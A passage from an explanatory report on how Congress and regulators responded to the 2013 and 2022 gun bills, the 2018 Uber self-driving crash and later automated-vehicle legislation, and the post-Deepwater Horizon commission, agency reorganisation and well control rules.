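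The pivotal politics model had a mixed record until Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, separated major laws that involve ideology from those that don't. They found that a wider gridlock interval went with fewer ideological laws and more non-ideological ones. Magazinnik's lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list factors the model leaves out, including parties, interest groups and spending on members' home areas. All of these affect gun bills. The model also leaves out lawmakers' concerns about future policy. *Dynamic pivotal politics* shows that lawmakers vote in a more polarised way when they expect today's policy to become the starting point for later ones. A senator who finds wider background checks acceptable might still vote against them for fear of what a later Congress would add.

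### The Senate votes of April 2013

Federal law makes licensed dealers check whether a buyer has a criminal record or another disqualification, but private sellers don't have to. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to extend checks to sales at gun shows and advertised sales, including those online. The amendment still let friends and relatives sell guns to each other without a check, and it prohibited a national gun registry.

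The Senate voted on this and six other gun amendments on 17 April 2013. Party leaders had agreed that each would need 60 votes.

| Amendment | Effect on gun restrictions | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| New federal penalties for gun trafficking | Tighter | 58–42 |
| Recognition of concealed-carry permits in other states | Looser | 57–43 |
| More protection for the gun rights of some veterans | Looser | 56–44 |
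| Wider background checks (Manchin–Toomey) | Tighter | 54–46 |
| Republican alternative with more prosecutions and no wider checks | Mixed | 52–48 |
| Limit on magazine size | Tighter | 46–54 |
| Ban on assault weapons | Tighter | 40–60 |

All seven failed, though five had majority support, including both proposals to loosen the law. The votes are a clear example of a gridlock interval. Four Republicans voted for wider background checks and five Democrats voted against them. One of those Democrats, Majority Leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but voted no so that he could bring it back later. Its real support was therefore 55, five short of the 60 votes needed. Even with 60, it would have gone to a Republican-controlled House whose leaders had promised nothing.

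The result is less surprising than polls make it look, because voters can be less enthusiastic about a particular law once they have heard the campaign against it. In a 2022 Gallup poll cited by Chen and Kappelman, 92 per cent of adults, including 90 per cent of Republicans, favoured background checks for all gun sales. But in 2016 Nevada approved a ballot measure for wider checks by less than one percentage point, and Maine rejected one. Senators from rural states probably understood the politics better than anyone relying on the polls.

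### The case made by gun-rights supporters

Opponents of the 2013 amendment objected that it would not have stopped the Sandy Hook shooting, because the gunman used weapons his mother had bought legally. They also argued that criminals who steal guns or buy them on the street would ignore the new rule, so the inconvenience would fall on people who obey the law. Many feared that the government could enforce wider checks only by keeping records of who owns guns, and that it could later use those records to confiscate the guns. The amendment banned a registry, but this didn't reassure people who thought a future Congress would lift the ban.

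Most of these opponents see owning a gun as a constitutional right and a means of self-defence. They don't accept that fewer guns would make them safer, because police may take minutes to arrive. When Florida let teachers carry guns after Parkland, Chuck Brannan, a Republican representative, said, "It allows the good guys to stop the bad." In July 2022 an armed shopper at a mall in Greenwood, Indiana, killed a gunman within seconds of the first shots. People who hold this view can fairly call a law that arms school staff a safety reform and say that legislators learned from the disaster.

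Their objection to the 2013 amendment was correct about Sandy Hook but is weaker for other shootings. The man who killed seven people around Odessa, Texas, in 2019 had failed a dealer's background check and later bought a rifle from a private seller. The Uvalde gunman bought his rifles legally from a dealer just after turning 18. Wider checks would not have stopped him, but a minimum age of 21 would have blocked the purchase. He might have found another gun, though that would have taken time and perhaps alerted someone. As for armed defenders, hundreds of officers came to the school in Uvalde but waited more than an hour before confronting him.

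Supporters of background checks were mainly trying to prevent everyday gun crime, which kills far more people than mass shootings do. But they presented the amendment as a response to Sandy Hook, which invited opponents to ask whether it would have prevented that shooting. Rand Paul took a similar risk when he said his bill on pathogen research could have prevented COVID-19.

### The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act

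Democrats held 50 Senate seats in 2022, five fewer than in 2013 (counting independents who sat with them), so they needed at least ten Republican votes. Fifteen Republicans joined them, and the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 to 33 on 23 June, 30 days after Uvalde. The House passed it the next day by 234 to 193, with 14 Republicans in favour, and President Biden signed it on 25 June.

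The act made it a federal crime to traffic guns or to buy one for someone who can't legally have it. Of the amendments that failed in 2013, the one on trafficking had come closest to passing. Buyers under 21 now face a longer check that covers juvenile and mental health records, which can delay a sale for up to ten business days. People convicted of a minor violent offence against a dating partner lose their gun rights for at least five years. The act also clarified which sellers need a dealer's licence and therefore have to run background checks.

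Most of the roughly $13 billion in the act paid for mental health care, school safety and violence prevention. States could use some of it for red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people judged dangerous, but a state that opposed such laws could spend its share on drug courts or similar programmes. A senator could therefore vote for the bill and get money for their state without committing the state to stricter gun laws.

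Negotiators left out wider background checks for private sales, a ban on assault weapons and a limit on magazine size. They also left out a minimum age of 21 for buying semi-automatic rifles, the measure most directly relevant to the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo, where both gunmen were 18. The House had passed an age limit two weeks earlier.

Uvalde may be part of the reason the 60th senator was willing to go beyond existing law, but the negotiators also looked for changes this senator might have accepted anyway. It helped that none of the ten Republicans who first endorsed the outline faced voters that year, and that four of them were retiring. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, also supported the bill. The deal came together in a month, but it was much smaller than the Manchin–Toomey amendment.

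### How the 2022 act has fared

By January 2024 the Justice Department said the longer checks had stopped more than 500 gun purchases by people under 21. By June it had charged more than 500 people under the new criminal provisions on trafficking and illegal purchases. These figures don't show how many shootings the act prevented.

The rules and grants were easier to undo. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a regulation, based partly on the act, that required many more gun sellers to get a licence. A federal judge in Texas blocked it for several states, and the Trump administration put it under review in April 2025. That month the Education Department also moved to end about $1 billion in school mental health grants, and the Justice Department cancelled many grants to local violence prevention groups. A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the Education Department had acted unlawfully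 towards grantees in the states that sued. The act provided most of its grant money for five fiscal years, ending on 30 September 2026, so any further money has to come from ordinary spending bills.

Repealing the gun provisions themselves would take 60 votes in the Senate, the same threshold that blocked the 2013 amendment. The provisions come close to lasting reform, though the duty to contact state and local authorities about younger buyers expires in 2032. Courts could also strike them down. On the day the Senate passed the act, the Supreme Court ruled that gun restrictions must fit the country's historical tradition, which gave opponents a new way to challenge them.

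An executive rule has no such protection. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, and killed 58 people that night. Congress did not ban the devices, but the first Trump administration did so by regulation. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2024, ruling that the machine gun statute did not cover bump stocks.

### Florida and Australia

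Polarisation and veto points are separate obstacles, although Congress has plenty of both. In 2018 Florida had a Republican legislature and governor, and could pass bills by simple majority. Three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at the school in Parkland, the state raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, extended its waiting period to rifles and created a red-flag law. The same act let some school staff carry guns. It passed the state Senate by 20 to 18 and the House by 67 to 50, so a three-fifths requirement would have stopped it in both chambers.

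A simple majority rule doesn't guarantee such a result. According to ProMarket, two Republican state representatives in Texas supported raising the purchase age for semi-automatic rifles to 21 after Uvalde, but the bill died. In Florida, the House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to lower the age back to 18. The state Senate let the bill die each time, so a single veto point has kept the reform in place.

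After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996, Australia's conservative prime minister, John Howard, wanted to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. The constitution left gun laws largely to the states, so six states and two territories had to legislate, and any of them could have refused. But there was little partisan division. The states and territories agreed on a plan within 12 days, and the opposition Labor Party supported it. Governments then bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns. American supporters of gun control often cite Australia as a model, while gun-rights supporters cite it as proof that registration leads to confiscation.

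Removing veto points in Washington would not reliably produce stricter gun laws. If a simple majority had been enough in April 2013, the Senate would have approved wider background checks, but also a requirement that every state honour other states' concealed-carry permits.

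## When the bill at hand does not fit the accident: the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. By then, the House had passed one bill on automated vehicles and a Senate committee had approved another. Both aimed to put more of these cars on the road and to limit what states could require of them. The crash made those aims harder to defend, and neither bill became law. By late 2026, Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of automated vehicles.

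### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records.

The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself around a fixed test route at about 44 mph. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 350 feet away. The software used an object's type and recent movements to predict its path. But each time it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

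| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
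| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, and a plan to slow down gradually |

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

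Police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. If it had braked fully at that moment, it would have narrowly missed her or hit her at much less than the actual 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but 17 out of 20 is a large margin.

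The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

It also held that Uber should have expected operators to stop paying attention. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. The company had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed such footage. Five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one, and it had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

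The last contributing factor was Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had moved test cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona did not review the safety of test programmes before they began. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had none for automated driving and only invited companies to publish their own safety assessments.

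The NTSB asked NHTSA to make those assessments compulsory and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March but did not make the assessments compulsory.

### Two bills written for a different purpose

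The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a recorded vote. A Senate committee unanimously approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, on 4 October, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018).

Federal vehicle standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. The law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The House bill would have raised that limit in steps to 100,000. The Senate bill would eventually have allowed more than 80,000, as Automotive Fleet's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill Stalled in Senate* (2018) reported.

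Both bills would also have preempted some state rules. The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles while states regulated drivers, but the law firm Steptoe noted that this distinction is less clear when the vehicle drives itself. The bills would have left licensing and registration to the states but barred them from regulating the design or performance of automated vehicles.

Parts of the bills did bear on the Tempe crash. Both would have made companies file safety reports, much as the NTSB later recommended. But NHTSA could not have kept a car off the road for having an inadequate report, so the bills lacked the review that the NTSB considered essential. The bills might also have prevented Arizona from adopting the NTSB's other main recommendation, a state panel to judge an automated car's safeguards, because such judgments come close to regulating the car's performance.

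Three Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Markey, had placed holds on the Senate bill before Herzberg died, signalling that they would refuse the unanimous consent needed for a quick vote. In March 2018 they and two colleagues wrote that the bill would allow deployment of the technology "before it is mature enough to enable specific new federal safety standards", as quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. A press report reposted by Consumer Watchdog listed Uber among the bill's supporters.

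Reason, a libertarian magazine sympathetic to the industry, reported that the crash had made cautious senators warier and given the critics' safety concerns more weight. In September, John Thune, the committee's Republican chairman, decided not to attach the bill to an aviation law that Congress had to pass, according to an update in Transportation for America's *Fundamentally flawed bill to govern automated vehicles springs back to life* (2018).

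Supporters answered the safety objection by arguing that if automated cars turned out to be safer than human drivers, years of delay could lead to far more deaths than test crashes would. This was a serious argument, since the NTSB itself told the Senate committee that 36,560 people had died on American highways in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error. But Uber's prototype provided no evidence that automated cars would be safer, and the bill contained no test for distinguishing safe systems from dangerous ones.

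### Preemption, exemption caps and arbitration

That missing test made preemption especially hard to settle. Industry wanted one national rule in place of many state rules. Safety groups might have accepted that in exchange for a demanding federal standard, but nobody knew how to write one. The problem remained in 2026, when Marc Scribner, a transport analyst who favours lighter rules, said in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* that "there isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is". The industry would therefore have gained preemption at once, years before the public got the standard that was supposed to replace state law.

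Letting states keep their stricter laws had ended the deadlock over oil spills, but it was less useful for passing a law on automated vehicles. Companies could already test and sell these vehicles in many states, so they had much less to gain from a federal law that left state rules alone. Bills on AI have run into the same problem.

The exemption cap was easier to compromise on because it was a number, and the two chambers had already chosen different ones. It was also irrelevant to the Tempe crash, because Uber's Volvo had a steering wheel and pedals, and Uber said every system required by federal standards had stayed on.

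Forced arbitration had even less to do with the crash. Companies often include a clause in their terms of service that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. JD Supra, a legal news site, explained that the bills did not mention such clauses and that lawyers who represent injured people wanted Congress to ban them for automated vehicles. A ban could have mattered to a passenger who had accepted a robotaxi company's terms, but Herzberg had not accepted any. Her husband and daughter reached a settlement with Uber within two weeks.

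Arbitration became one of the last obstacles to the bill. In December 2018 the American Association for Justice, the lawyers' trade group, said it could support new language on arbitration and preemption. Later that week it opposed the bill because of changes to other sections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. The article described the group's backing as critical to winning Democratic votes. Blumenthal told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that many provisions still did "not go far enough to protect American consumers".

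The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* blamed the lawyers for the deadlock. The institute, a free-market think tank, had a point that arbitration was a minor issue in a vehicle safety bill. But the five senators had objected to the bill's safety provisions months before those last negotiations, and an arbitration ban would not have resolved their objections.

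Both bills expired in January 2019. The NTSB published its recommendations ten months later, so Congress never had a bill and a finished investigation at the same time. A narrow bill on road testing, with a review of each company's plan and rules for supervising operators, would have fit the crash much better. Congress never voted on such a bill, which would have given the industry little in return.

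### What happened without a statute

Uber suspended its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, barred the company from testing in the state. When Uber resumed on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed the software to retain an object's tracking history. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. These improvements applied only to Uber, which sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

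In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The rogue-operator account of Upper Big Branch had at least blamed the company that ran the mine, whereas criminal blame in Tempe fell on an employee whose inattention Uber had failed to plan for.

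NHTSA took the main federal step in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, and NHTSA could fine those that ignored the order. The reports showed regulators where crashes were happening, but the order set no standard for how a vehicle should drive.

NHTSA issued the order under its existing investigative powers, so it could also loosen the order without Congress. The order survived a change of government, but an amendment that took effect in June 2025 weakened it. The amendment gave companies five days to report serious crashes. Companies also no longer had to report automated-driving crashes with very minor damage, or driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away.

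States controlled whether companies could operate at all. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department for testing and for driverless operation, and a separate state commission licenses paid rides. The hardest case for that system came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

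The motor vehicle department said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed that account, though lawyers it later hired found that its staff had failed to point out the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and Congress again passed no law.

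### Federal bills in late 2026

Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced similar bills in 2020 and 2021 and worked together on a new draft, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. The draft would require each manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. The requirement is an attempt to get around the lack of a performance standard, since companies can make the case in different ways.

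The old disagreement returned anyway. The draft would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that it didn't require them to submit the cases to regulators routinely. According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, the version Latta introduced in February 2026 would bar state laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale of automated driving systems. It would also stop states from demanding crash data that companies already sent to a federal database.

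Those reports would cover deaths, injuries that put someone in hospital, airbag deployments and similar events. They would not cover a robotaxi that stalls and blocks a fire engine, which was one of the Democrats' main concerns after a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in traffic. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship, and on 10 February a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. The full committee later approved a broader vehicle safety bill by 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*, but left out major provisions on automated vehicles.

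Legislation on driverless trucks did better. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion highway bill that includes a federal framework for them. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reported the vote, but despite the title, the full House had not voted. The bill would put crash reporting into statute and require a human on board when a truck carries hazardous materials. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* adds that it leaves liability to the courts and changes nothing on the road until the Transportation Department has written a safety standard. Requiring the standard first and avoiding the dispute over liability may have made the truck provisions easier to accept. But the vote is weak evidence of support for them, because members of both parties wanted the road money.

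The highway bill never reached the House floor. Land Line expected Congress to extend the current law and leave the larger bill to the next Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027 (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*). Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the House transportation committee, has said he won't start from scratch. Transport reform groups want him to, partly because they think the bill would let untested vehicles onto the road too quickly (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

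The vehicle bill closest to passing in early December deals with a different subject, a ban on vehicles and connected components linked to China. Its sponsors had reached a bipartisan deal, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The Trump administration was working on federal rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. Those rules could supply the standard that Congress has lacked since 2017.

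### Whether existing powers were enough

Some of the industry's defenders doubt that the missing statute matters. NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, even if no standard covers the part that failed. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct software that had let some of them pass stopped school buses. California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads 22 days after the dragging, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. States and cities can also refuse to allow driverless cars. In November 2026 a committee of Washington's city council rejected driverless taxis on a 3–3 vote, though Waymo already operated in 15 other cities, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

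The safety record also supports them. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* reports that Waymo's analysis of 271 million driverless miles found 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have over comparable distances. Waymo has an interest in that figure, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. A strict federal law in 2018 might have delayed those benefits.

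But these figures come from one company with a mature system. They can't show that state permits made the system safe, because Waymo has grown both in states with strict rules and in states with few. The recall power also works best on a known fault in a vehicle's design. NHTSA could have required Uber to correct its software after the crash, but a recall is a poor way to find out before a crash that a company has put one person in a prototype and seldom checks whether they are watching the road.

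State permits can deal with that in advance, but only where a state chooses to require a real review. Uber avoided California's permit rules in 2016 by moving its cars to Arizona. The NTSB found in 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, that Arizona still had no safety review for test programmes. The Cruise case showed a different weakness: California's regulators depended on the company to tell them what its car had done. Existing powers have worked reasonably well for stopping a robotaxi service after a serious crash, but they were not enough for road testing. The NTSB's proposed review of testing would have addressed the failures in Tempe without preempting any state law.

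## What takes the place of a law: commissions, reorganised agencies and industry bodies

Congress passed no law on drilling safety after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, but the four usual substitutes for legislation followed. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling and wrote new safety rules. Oil companies set up a body to improve their own practices. By late 2026 the department had put most of the old agency back together and proposed a third round of changes to its main drilling rule.

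### How the substitutes differ

A commission can spend months studying the causes of a disaster, which legislators have no time to do, and its findings are harder to dismiss if its members come from both parties. But its recommendations aren't binding, and it usually dissolves soon after it reports. Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill couldn't compel witnesses to testify. The House voted to give it that power, but the Senate never did.

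A reorganisation changes who regulates an industry, and perhaps their priorities, but companies still face the same rules. A department head can often order a reorganisation alone, and a successor can reverse it the same way.

Agency rules bind companies, which can be fined for breaking them, but the rules must be authorised by a statute. A 1953 law on offshore leasing let the Interior Department demand better blowout preventers, but only Congress could abolish the limit on what a company pays for a spill. Rewriting a rule takes longer than reorganising an office because the agency must take public comments and may face lawsuits.

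An industry body can use the companies' own engineers, who often know more than the government's. But it has only as much power as its members accept. The same is true of the voluntary AI accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

### The presidential commission

Obama announced the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling on 22 May 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf. The commission worked for about six months and reported on 11 January 2011. Its 398-page report made about 15 recommendations, according to ENR's *Oil Spill Panel Calls for New Federal Safety Body*. The commission wanted a new safety agency inside the Interior Department, completely separate from the officials who lease offshore areas to oil companies. It also wanted drilling rules at least as strict as Norway's, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill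 Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The oil industry objected mainly to what the commission said about the industry as a whole. The commission had concluded that the mistakes behind the blowout "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry" (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). The American Petroleum Institute (API) replied that the commission was judging everyone "based on its study of a single incident" (National Geographic, 2011). One accident is weak evidence of how other companies drill, but the commission's case for new rules also rested on its study of the regulator, which oversaw every company in the Gulf.

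Many of the recommendations needed an act of Congress, and Claims Journal (2011) reported that Republicans, who had just won control of the House, were critical of extensive new regulation. The main recommendations had very different outcomes, depending on who had to act on them.

| Recommendation | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety regulation from leasing | Interior Department, or Congress to make it permanent | The department separated them by 2011 and recombined them in 2026 |
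| Strengthen drilling rules | Interior Department | New rules from 2010 to 2016, with later revisions |
| Make drilling companies pay for their regulation | Congress | Still waiting for Congress in 2013 |
| Revise the $75 million limit on spill liability | Congress | No action by Congress; the department proposed about $134 million in 2014 |
| Set up an independent industry safety institute | Oil companies | They set one up inside the API |

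The commission disbanded two months after its report, according to HuffPost, so nobody in government had the job of following up. Its seven members formed a private organisation, Oil Spill Commission Action, and published the report cards that gave Congress a D and then a D+. The first also gave the administration a B and the industry a C+, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). But a year later the former commissioners found that the Interior Department was carrying out reforms more slowly than before, according to Taylor's *Former spill commissioners have ‘major concern’ with Congress’ inaction* (2013).

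### Splitting the regulator and merging it again

The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The service leased offshore areas, collected the government's revenue from them and policed the companies that drilled there. Its officials therefore had reason to keep drilling going but also had to be willing to stop it. The commission concluded that this led to "a confusion of goals that weakened the agency's effectiveness".

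The Interior Department ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010, eight months before the Deepwater Horizon commission reported, and completed it in 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety, and a third office took over revenue collection.

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that giving safety its own bureau meant a safety official was always at the regular meetings between the department's political leaders and its bureau heads. Before the split, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident.

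An interior secretary's order had created this arrangement, so a later order could end it. Ryan Zinke, President Trump's first interior secretary, considered merging the leasing and safety bureaus in 2017. Doug Burgum, interior secretary in Trump's second term, announced a merger in April 2026, and on 10 July he signed an order that recombined the bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The order took effect immediately, though the department is making the change in phases.

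The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives the reasons for merging the two bureaus. They had separate leaders, computer systems and support staff, although their main offices were already in the same places. It also argues that a single agency could consider safety at every stage of a project, from the lease to the removal of the platform. The department said that the safety rules written since 2010 remained fully in force and that the revenue office would stay separate. Erik Milito, head of the National Ocean Industries Association, said that two agencies running the same statute can cause "inconsistencies and delays", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*.

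On the conflict of interest, the department argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies, "not organizational deficiencies" in the old agency. The companies did make the mistakes that caused the blowout, but the commission also found that the old agency's mixed duties had made it a weaker regulator. The department's argument resembles the rogue-operator account, except that it clears an agency rather than an industry. Investigators at Upper Big Branch likewise held the mine's owner responsible but also found that better inspections might have prevented the explosion.

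Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate the plan. They feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight". The commission's lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). Juliette Kayyem, who helped run the federal response to the spill, rejected the case for efficiency, arguing that rules for dangerous industries are supposed to slow things down.

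Cruickshank thinks a combined agency can still give safety a high priority if its leaders want it to, but the split was meant to protect safety when leaders don't make it a priority. The order does require the new agency's director to set "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement within nine months. The acting director, Matthew Giacona, was also acting director of the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*.

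Staff cuts may matter more than the merger. Northey and Stevenson report that the two bureaus employed about 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 in the spring of 2026, and that the administration wanted to cut that to 874. Its budget proposal would cut funding by 42 per cent, while a House spending bill proposed cuts of 20 per cent for leasing and 11 per cent for safety. The safety bureau's top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that his office was "below sustainable levels". The administration put him on leave after the comment made news.

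These figures cover all staff, not just inspectors. Burgum says he wants more inspectors and is saving on information technology, communications and personnel offices. Some employees who worked on offshore wind could also move to oil and gas. But a 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming years, and the new agency must also oversee seabed mining, which is new to American waters. If companies buy many of those leases, a smaller workforce will have more to inspect.

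### The well control rule

The Interior Department issued its first new rules on well design and safety management in October 2010, but did not finish the most important rule, on well control, until April 2016. That rule brought together the requirements for blowout preventers and related equipment, and tightened the standards for designing, cementing and monitoring wells.

Trump ordered a review a year later. The department published a weaker version in May 2019. By then it had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the original, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The new version removed some detailed requirements for monitoring wells from shore. It also let companies use independent specialists who did not need the bureau's prior approval to certify their equipment.

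The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) reports changes to 71 of the rule's 342 provisions, about a fifth. The bureau said it compared each change with 424 recommendations from 26 reports on the disaster and found no conflict. Environmental groups sued that June, arguing that the bureau had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. The Journal of Petroleum Technology looked at three prominent sections and described the bureau's staff as cautious. The number of changed provisions doesn't show how much the changes affect safety, because a single change to a blowout preventer can matter more than many changes to paperwork.

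The Biden administration restored some of the lost requirements in 2023 and added others. With some exceptions, blowout preventers must be able at all times to close and seal a well at the highest pressure expected there, according to the Interior Department (2023). Companies must begin investigating a failed preventer within 90 days, report failures to the bureau as well as to a designated third party, and submit the qualifications of the specialists who certify their equipment.

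In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed to loosen the last three of these. Companies would have 120 days to begin an investigation. They would send failure reports only to the third party, where the bureau has designated one, and would keep the specialists' qualifications on file in case the bureau asked for them. The requirement to seal the well would stay. The environmental group NRDC objects in *16 Years after Deepwater Horizon, We’re Charging in the Wrong Direction* that the public would lose access to the failure reports and that slower investigations would make blowouts more likely.

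The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that the changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year. It is hard to see why the department proposed changes that would save so little, but also hard to describe them as the end of the 2016 rule. Losing the failure reports is the most serious of the three changes, because regulators use them to spot defects before they cause accidents. The bureau says it could still see the results and trends.

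Most of the well control rule has therefore survived three changes of president. Each rewrite has taken about a year from published proposal to final version, and neither administration tried to repeal the whole rule. Other rules may be less secure. In August 2026 the department proposed changes to the Obama administration's rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

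### Two industry bodies compared

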